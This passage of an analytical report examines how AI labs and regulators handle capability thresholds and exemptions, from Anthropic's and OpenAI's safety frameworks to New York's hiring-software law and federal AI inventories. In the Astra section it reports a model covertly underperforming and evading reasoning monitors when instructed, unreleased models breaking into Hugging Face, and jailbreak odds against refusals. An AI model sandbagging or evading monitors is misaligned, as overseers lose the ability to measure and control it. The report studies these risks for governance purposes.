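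The finding also doesn't seem to meet the standard Anthropic stated for Opus 4, that a model needs stronger safeguards unless it is "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Opus 4.6's margin was unclear, yet Anthropic declared the model below the threshold rather than unresolved. Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including this threshold.

Anthropic had similar difficulty with advanced biological weapons. In one trial, experts used Opus 4.6 to write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and other experts counted the critical errors, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, so a model would have to perform better to trigger the warning. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, which is above both thresholds.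 Anthropic still described the result as less clear than it would like, partly because it has limited access to information about who might attempt such an attack and what they would need.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic had not had enough time to test the model properly, though the blogger would probably have accepted its release with the existing precautions. The post also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who found the grounds for keeping the model below ASL-4 flimsy and worried that Claude models did so much of the evaluation. Anthropic had disclosed that staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, under time pressure. The company saw no significant risk in this case, because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals, but acknowledged that a less trustworthy model could interfere with its own tests.

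### Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on recent tests and expert assessments. A model at this level can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding it.

Before it had a firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

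OpenAI described the monitoring on 18 August. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This applies the "cannot rule out" standard to individual alerts, and the deadline limits how long the model keeps working while staff discuss one. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

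OpenAI also disclosed that it had stopped some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused any development over safety before. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the doubts about Astra, because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and the company was tightening its security for that reason too.

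OpenAI's framework required sufficient safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and a halt until the company had specified them. While OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level but had not confirmed it, the company decided which work on Astra was safe enough to continue under stricter conditions and paused the rest. On 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, described safeguards that it considered sufficient. This order of events made the requirement easier to meet, because Astra was never officially Critical without specified safeguards.

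#### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have remembered some of the flaws from training. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model.

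In the most realistic tests, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. Its first attack on the browser worked only against a version without some of the usual protections. The experts therefore asked it to try the official release, and it succeeded 12 hours later.

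Some evidence weighed against the Critical label. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It did solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that wanted to avoid the label could have used the failures to argue that Astra couldn't yet defeat "many" hardened systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI rightly gave more weight to the successes, because a model's failures are weaker evidence of what it can do.

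OpenAI still relied on inability arguments for other dangers. It found that Astra was below Critical for biology and below High for AI self-improvement, but both findings assume that the model did its best in the tests. In separate experiments, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it. On one set of questions, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance, though it had no evidence that Astra had done this without instructions. Covert underperformance could make the biology and self-improvement findings wrong, but not the cyber finding, because a model can't fake breaking into a browser.

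#### The case for releasing it

To guard against attackers using Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, added classifiers and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. To guard against Astra taking harmful actions on its own, the company relied on training and on automated monitoring that can pause or end a task.

Without the other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get past its refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is

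1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83.

The refusals therefore couldn't support the release without the other layers. Four outside firms tested the safeguards together and found no jailbreak that OpenAI would have counted as serious. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, and it added countermeasures.

OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring could miss misbehaviour or react too late. In the experiments on hiding deliberate mistakes, Astra could conceal its intentions from some monitors when told to. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions often did much better, though not at catching deliberate underperformance. OpenAI argued that Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so the monitors should have less to catch. It may be reasonable to offset weaker evidence about one safeguard with stronger evidence about another, as OpenAI did here, but the framework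 contains no guidance on how to do so.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended accepting the safeguards as sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership agreed. They relied on an internal report. Only a summary is public, because the full version could help attackers. OpenAI again judged its first Critical model by whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, wording that AI Lab Watch had criticised as too vague.

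### How the labs resolved their doubts

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in doubt | Helping novices make CBRN weapons | Replacing a junior AI researcher | Breaking into well-protected systems unaided |
| Main evidence | Proxy tasks and outside experts | Survey of 16 staff | Benchmarks and supervised attacks on real software |
| Finding at release | Undecided | Below the threshold | Over the threshold |
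| Response | ASL-3 safeguards for the first time | ASL-3 safeguards and a sabotage report | Work paused, then new safeguards and limited access |

In each case the lab did more than it would have for a model clearly below the threshold. A rule requiring proof of danger would have let Opus 4 keep the older safeguards and all work on Astra continue until September.

Acting on doubt required less of Anthropic than of OpenAI, however. Anthropic had already prepared the safeguards for Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 needed only another report. Astra is better evidence that a lab will act on doubt when doing so requires a sacrifice, because OpenAI delayed training and gave up computing power. But the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI another strong reason to improve its security.

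These are also only the doubts that the labs chose to disclose. If a lab wrongly thought a model was clearly below a threshold, it would have had no doubt to report. This could easily have happened at Anthropic. If the company had surveyed only the eleven employees who first answered "unlikely", the result would have been unanimous, and the company would have had less reason to write about a gray zone.

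In each of these cases, a lab that treated its model as dangerous still had to make an open risk judgment about whether its safeguards were sufficient. That judgment was at least as hard as the one about capability, and the same executives made it. No lab has yet said publicly that it could neither rule out a dangerous capability nor find safeguards good enough for release, so nobody knows whether the standard would stop a release permanently. When OpenAI announced its pause in August 2026, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were taking precautions such as releasing models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping.

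## Which form is easier to game?

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed doubts about Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Astra, but a developer that wants an exemption its system doesn't merit has good reason to hide such doubts. It can describe or divide the system to make it seem to fit a condition on a closed list. Under an open risk judgment, it can choose the evidence or the assessor, or interpret a vague word in its own favor. Judgments seem easier to game, but how likely outsiders are to catch either kind of gaming depends mostly on whether anyone has to publish the exemption.

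### Ways to game a list and a judgment

The simplest way to game a list is to describe the product differently without changing it, as when the seller of a ranking tool calls it a search function. Splitting the tool into modules also works, which is why the European Commission wants to assess linked modules as one system. If a condition contains a number, a developer can stop just short of it. Anthropic once required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a 3.9-fold increase could have avoided one.

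Some changes made to fit a condition are legitimate. If a provider removes the ranking feature and the tool now only files CVs, the list has worked, because the tool no longer ranks applicants. The provider is gaming the list if the risk stays the same and only the classification changes.

A developer that has to argue for low risk can start by selecting which evidence to report. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of ten available tests has an independent 70% chance of revealing it. If the developer picks three tests in advance and reports every result, the chance that all three miss the ability is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If it runs all ten and reports only three that missed, it can produce a report that looks the same to a reader whenever at least three tests miss, which happens about 62% of the time.

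A lab can also avoid running a test whose result it might not like. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, lists "deliberate ignorance" among the ways companies evade monitoring. It also cites research on air quality that found false data from both regulated companies and third-party auditors. Hiring an outside assessor is therefore not always a safeguard, as the Nimrod case also showed. Finally, a developer can choose what a word like "significant" means after seeing the results.

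A false claim to a listed exception is usually easier to disprove than a misleading risk argument, because it is short and specific. If a developer claims an exception for a tool that only sorts documents, anyone who sees the tool rank applicants knows the claim is false. A risk argument gives readers more to examine, but it doesn't reveal which tests the developer left out, and critics can rarely prove their point when they dispute what a vague word means. A list loses this advantage if its conditions depend on facts that outsiders can't observe, or if developers don't have to say which condition they are relying on.

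### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has both of these weaknesses. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion have had to obtain an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers software that produces a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, if the employer does one of three things:

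- relies on that output alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

These conditions define the law's scope and are not strictly exemptions, but employers can game them in the same way. The law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 34%, and an interview and a written test 33% each. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law no longer applies, although applicants would hardly notice the difference. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties.

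Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. They don't have to report that decision, and the city keeps no central register of audits. The drafters narrowed the law's scope late in the process, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

For *Null Compliance*, researchers had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. The employers were drawn at random from a longer list, mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers about anything the students might have missed.

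They found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer with no published audit might not have used such software, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't cover it. It might also have still been looking for an auditor, or have hidden an unfavourable result. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell lawful silence from a violation. The share of employers that published an audit when the law required one could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 253 silent employers with New York jobs used covered software, to 100%, if none of them did.

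The employers' replies didn't settle the question. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company used such software elsewhere but chose not to use it for jobs in New York. The city might welcome this kind of avoidance, since the company's New York applicants no longer faced unaudited software.

The results that employers did publish provide better evidence of evasion. The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US employers generally try to stay above 0.8, because a lower ratio can prompt a discrimination inquiry. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that. Several auditors also said clients had paid for audits of covered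 software and then declined to publish them.

The penalties help explain this, because an employer with a bad audit result may save money by breaking the law. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiff win.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had particular difficulty when employers disclosed nothing,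 according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has committed to most of the recommended improvements, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The state's review makes it harder to believe that the silence was mostly lawful. It doesn't give a violation rate for the city, though, because the 17 cases were only potential violations and some may involve the same company.

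### The US government's exemptions for its own AI

US federal agencies also classify their own systems, but they have to publish the results. OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires safeguards for high-impact uses, such as testing, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. It gives agencies three ways to avoid some or all of these safeguards.

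| Route | What the agency has to establish | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that a use isn't high-impact | The use doesn't meet the definition, for example because the output isn't a principal basis for a decision | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer | Public summary with a justification |
| Waiver | A safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision | Public summary with a justification, a report to OMB within 30 days and a yearly review |
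| Pilot | The project is limited in scale and duration, and people can opt out where possible | The chief AI officer | Central record within the agency |

A finding is easier to obtain than a waiver, which needs a senior official's approval every year. A finding also frees the agency from all the required safeguards at once, while a waiver lifts only those listed in it.

Agencies use findings much more than waivers. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 3,611 uses of AI in agencies' 2025 inventories. Of these, 445 are high-impact, and another 110 were "presumed high-impact" but agencies found that they were not. There appears to be no official total for waivers. When the deadline for the safeguards passed in April 2026, the government technology news site FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories didn't mention waivers (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies.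 Not all were ready*). Its one example of a waiver was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department lists that tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why it needed a waiver.

Agencies used official relief much more under the previous administration's rules. In 2024, they obtained extensions of up to a year for 206 of the 227 risky uses they had initially reported, according to MeriTalk.

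The small number of waivers doesn't mean that agencies have nearly all the safeguards in place. For about 71% of high-impact uses, the 2025 inventory has no information on whether the agency has tested the system. Some of those systems were not yet in use, and agencies filed the inventory before the April deadline. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that even among high-impact systems already in use, more than 85% lacked some of the required information.

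#### What the findings show

The 110 findings do not by themselves show gaming, because a list of presumed high-impact uses will include some harmless ones, and the memo lets agencies correct that. Brookings also compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Among the systems it could match, agencies labelled 175 as risky in 2024 and high-impact in 2025. Another 32 lost the label, and eight gained it. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

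Critics think the phrase "principal basis" is too easy to use as an excuse. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI rules, told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would produce more false positives, but officials would have less room to choose the answer they wanted.

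In 2024, the health department listed a system for handling reports about the safety of children released from its care, and said the software would recommend which reports to prioritise. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department judged that this use was not high-impact (FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*). The change may be justified if the software no longer helps prioritise reports, but if it still does, the department has changed only the description. The inventory doesn't contain enough detail to tell which happened.

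In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI inventory. It downgraded an identity-checking system for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously reported. It also relabelled as a pilot a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 (FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026)). Reporters could spot both changes by comparing the new inventory with the old one. The department also raised an airport screening tool from a lower category to high-impact.

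Federal guidance on hiring makes it easier to justify a finding that software was not a principal basis for a decision. OPM advises that software that scores or ranks applicants typically isn't one if, among other conditions, an authorised official reviews and certifies the results. It adds that officials who merely approve the software's output have made the software a principal basis. But applicants can't see whether an official read their applications or just signed the list.

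Homeland Security has since given itself a much broader power. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. This power turns even a list of prohibited uses into an open risk judgment. According to Wilkinson's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), a waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the officer needs no independent review, doesn't have to notify Congress or the public, and can leave a waiver in force indefinitely.

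### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At launch, OpenAI listed measures against misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

The framework also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. It argued that the High rating for cybersecurity was enough to trigger the requirement.

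OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

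Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that even if it wasn't, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Midas Project also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI based the finding on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

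OpenAI applied the High safeguards for cybersecurity even though it wrote in the safety report that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it concluded that the model was not capable enough to need more protection. The cautious cyber rating is evidence against bad faith, since a company trying to avoid all safeguards could have argued that the model was below High. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether the model met it, and it published its interpretation only when it released the model.

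The dispute mattered legally because of SB 53, a California law in effect since January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow them, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Fines for violations can run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In February, the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

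SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a vague promise is harder to break. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, companies would have more reason to write clearly.

### Models without a timely safety report

Two disputes in 2025 were about whether a model needed a safety report at release. In March, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, the document in which it reports safety tests. Google said the card was missing because the release was "experimental", although it made the model available to free users within days. It published a model card about three weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety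 commitment it had signed in 2024. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a better case than Google because the company released a more capable model, o3, the same week and published a report on it. OpenAI later added some of GPT-4.1's safety results to a public web page. Still, a model can pose new risks even if it isn't its developer's most capable.

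Each company decided for itself what "experimental" and "frontier" meant, though both terms look like fixed categories. A list of exemptions gives little protection if the developer can define its terms when it releases a model. Calling a public release experimental is a particularly weak reason for delay, since the label doesn't reduce what users can do with the model.

These omissions were at least easy to notice, because people knew the models existed and could see that the reports were missing. A job applicant in New York usually doesn't know whether the employer uses hiring software, so they can learn very little from a missing audit.

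### Comparing the evidence

New York City and the federal government offer the closest comparison between the two forms, because both have rules that depend on how much an employer relies on its software. New York sets fixed conditions on the weight given to the software, while the federal memo uses the vaguer phrase "a principal basis". In both cases, the weighing happens inside a personnel office, so New York's more precise wording does little to help outsiders check how much an employer relies on the software.

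The duty to publish made a bigger difference. Outsiders can count the 110 federal findings, criticise the reasons and notice when an agency deletes something. In New York, the researchers could not establish that any silent employer had broken the law. OpenAI's critics needed the published framework and safety report to make their accusation.

However, publication exposes disputes more easily than it settles them, and disputes over risk judgments are harder to settle than disputes over listed exceptions. The Midas Project could quote OpenAI's framework, but it could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because nobody had a definitive test for it. If an exemption depended on a tool not ranking applicants, one demonstration of it ranking them would refute the claim to the exemption.

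This advantage of lists is still mostly theoretical, because providers haven't yet used the EU's four conditions with real costs at stake. The New York and federal cases also involve different employers and penalties, so they can't show how often the same developer would game each form.

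## What happens when a listed condition no longer fits?

A fixed condition can fail even when nobody games it. Framework writers choose something easy to check, such as a date, a named test or an amount of computing power, because it goes along with a danger that is harder to check. As the technology changes, the condition can stop indicating that danger. Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, so it has the longest record of what happens when conditions no longer fit.

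### Anthropic's 2024 compliance review

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted to breaking some of its own rules and gave reasons for four shortfalls. The company explained that its teams had used a three-day delay in one round of tests to draw out more of the model's capabilities, which improved the tests. Meeting the deadline would have complied with the rule but produced weaker evidence.

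The policy had also named some placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered a better measure of the intended benchmark, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of an ambiguous clause, Anthropic should have amended the policy before switching.

The third problem was the sixfold safety buffer. To confirm it, testers would have had to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform. Nobody knew how to do that with confidence, so more diligence would hardly have helped. In one domain, Anthropic relied on observed trends and rough estimates instead.

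The last shortfall had little to do with rigidity. Some tests left out basic techniques such as "best-of-N", in which a model attempts a task several times and testers keep the best result. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A test that allowed only one attempt could make a fairly capable model look weak. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in an internal report and thought it had probably not underestimated its models' capabilities by much.

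The company concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. The first three shortfalls support the case for flexibility, and the fourth supports only the case for tracking. Anthropic gave similar reasons for two changes in the policy that followed. It lengthened the interval between tests because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It stopped specifying tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each set, and because predefined tests might miss new risks or require more caution than the danger warranted.

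In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another promise, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. It considered this needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Under the old promise, unlike the new one, outsiders would have known which results counted as dangerous before there was a model that could get them.

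Anthropic now calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid", but it still uses its numbered safety levels to describe protections already in place. This distinction is reasonable because the company knows what its current protections consist of and would have to guess what a much more capable model will need.

### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been especially hard to define. Until February 2026, the policy had two such thresholds, and the lower one was the ability to replace a junior researcher. The rewrite removed the lower threshold, along with the commitment to write an affirmative case about misaligned goals once a model crossed it. It kept one threshold, for AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". GovAI points out that this was how Anthropic had previously defined the higher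 threshold.

Readers soon noticed that the new wording was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubles the rate at which AI systems improve, or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Suppose AI tools make a company's researchers twice as productive, but experiments still have to wait for chips, so the yearly gain in effective compute rises from ninefold to twentyfold. Doubling the rate of progress would take an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first meaning, under which this company would still be below the threshold.

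Anthropic called the April revision minor on its updates page. In the policy's changelog, it described the changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold to better reflect the company's intent.

Under a July ruling, AI tools that merely offset a slowdown would not cross the threshold either. The current wording also drops the fixed comparison with 2018–2024. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

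Both clarifications made the threshold harder to reach. They also fitted Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But Anthropic made these clarifications a few months after it had struggled to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do a junior researcher's job, so the narrower reading was convenient for the company, even if it was correct.

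### The dispute over the February 2026 rewrite

The strongest criticism of the rewrite was that it removed Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Critics say that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as binding, and that people relied on it when choosing where to work or what kind of regulation to support. They had expected the company to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to stop, which they saw as the point of the policy. In their view, Anthropic dropped the promise once it began to constrain the company.

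Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself. He argues that the old form led to poor decisions. At the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which he thinks no lab could achieve in the time available without something close to a pause. Anyone assessing a model therefore knew that finding it had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable findings as a result, but he says he felt the pressure. GovAI describes the same problem as a perverse incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold.

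He also thinks that fixed targets drew effort away from better uses. Work on preventing the theft of model weights, for example, may have displaced many small improvements to ordinary security. He still sees a use for targets. He thinks the policy made Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks stronger than they would otherwise have been, because its goal for them was demanding but achievable. Staff in many departments had to cooperate to meet that goal, and a public commitment helped to get their attention.

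The timing partly supports each side. Karnofsky began pressing for the change in February 2025, a year before the doubts about Opus 4.6, so it was not a hurried response to that model. However, he also thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the most demanding thresholds within about two years, and he preferred to change the policy before a crisis. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than the tone of the argument suggests. Anthropic could see that the promise might soon require a pause and thought it would be a mistake to pause alone, while the critics wanted a promise that would hold in that situation.

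The promise was also weaker than many people thought. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

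GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund first reacted to the rewrite rather negatively but became more positive on closer reading. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have left it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

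Williams and Freund still see a loss in dropping the promise. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and that disclosing such a risk in a report will cause less alarm than a pause would have. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards and relax them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. They note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why.

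Karnofsky's point about incentives is the most persuasive argument for the rewrite, but it applies to any threshold with burdensome consequences. Every such threshold gives a lab a reason to stay below it, and removing the consequences also removes the protection. His argument is stronger against the security requirement, which Anthropic had set without knowing whether anyone could meet it. But a company can replace an impossible requirement with a difficult one and still promise to stop if it fails to meet the new one.

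### OpenAI's plan to rewrite its framework

OpenAI's framework stopped fitting for a different reason. Its safeguards focused on release and large-scale internal use. A model under development needed OpenAI's full safeguards against severe harm only if it reached the Critical level. But the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It disclosed that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, the work it had considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The new rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That condition depends on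 what a model can do and what it has access to, so OpenAI can apply it without first deciding whether the model is Critical.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, when the Critical level was still hypothetical. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

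While the rewrite is pending, OpenAI has added detailed rules to its daily work. On 18 November it published safeguards for the research, internal use and release stages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Models are trained without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research jobs, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

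These OpenAI rules are as rigid as anything in Anthropic's first policy, but here the rigidity is useful. A training run is either connected to the internet or it isn't, and the reason for disconnecting it doesn't depend on predicting what the next model will be able to do. The rules may also become outdated, for instance if models learn to get information out through another channel, but OpenAI could then add a rule for that channel and keep the old one.

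### Compute thresholds in California and the EU

Legislators chose training compute as a trigger because developers can estimate it before a model exists and because adding compute was for years the main way to make models more capable. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

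In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report by 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage stating that many of the models used "considerably less", and reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run.

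Whether a model escapes a law depends on how the law counts.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data |
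| Can the law cover a model below the threshold? | Not as a "frontier model" | Yes, if the Commission designates it |
| Can a model above the threshold escape? | No | Yes, if the provider shows that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
| Who can change the figure? | The state legislature | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

California's threshold and Anthropic's figure both include reinforcement learning, so by the company's own numbers, most of its 2026 models appear to fall below the threshold. For those models, Anthropic would not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires before the release of a new frontier model, although it publishes system cards anyway.

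SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a company, because its main duties apply to developers that have trained at least one frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Commenting on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the frontier-model threshold. The law would then cover Anthropic's policy for those models, but not necessarily for a cheaper model that is nearly as capable.

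The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so "under 10²⁶" could describe models on either side of it. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the initial training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 8 × 10²⁵ is below California's threshold but eight times the EU's. A model below the EU's threshold would avoid its presumption, but the Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

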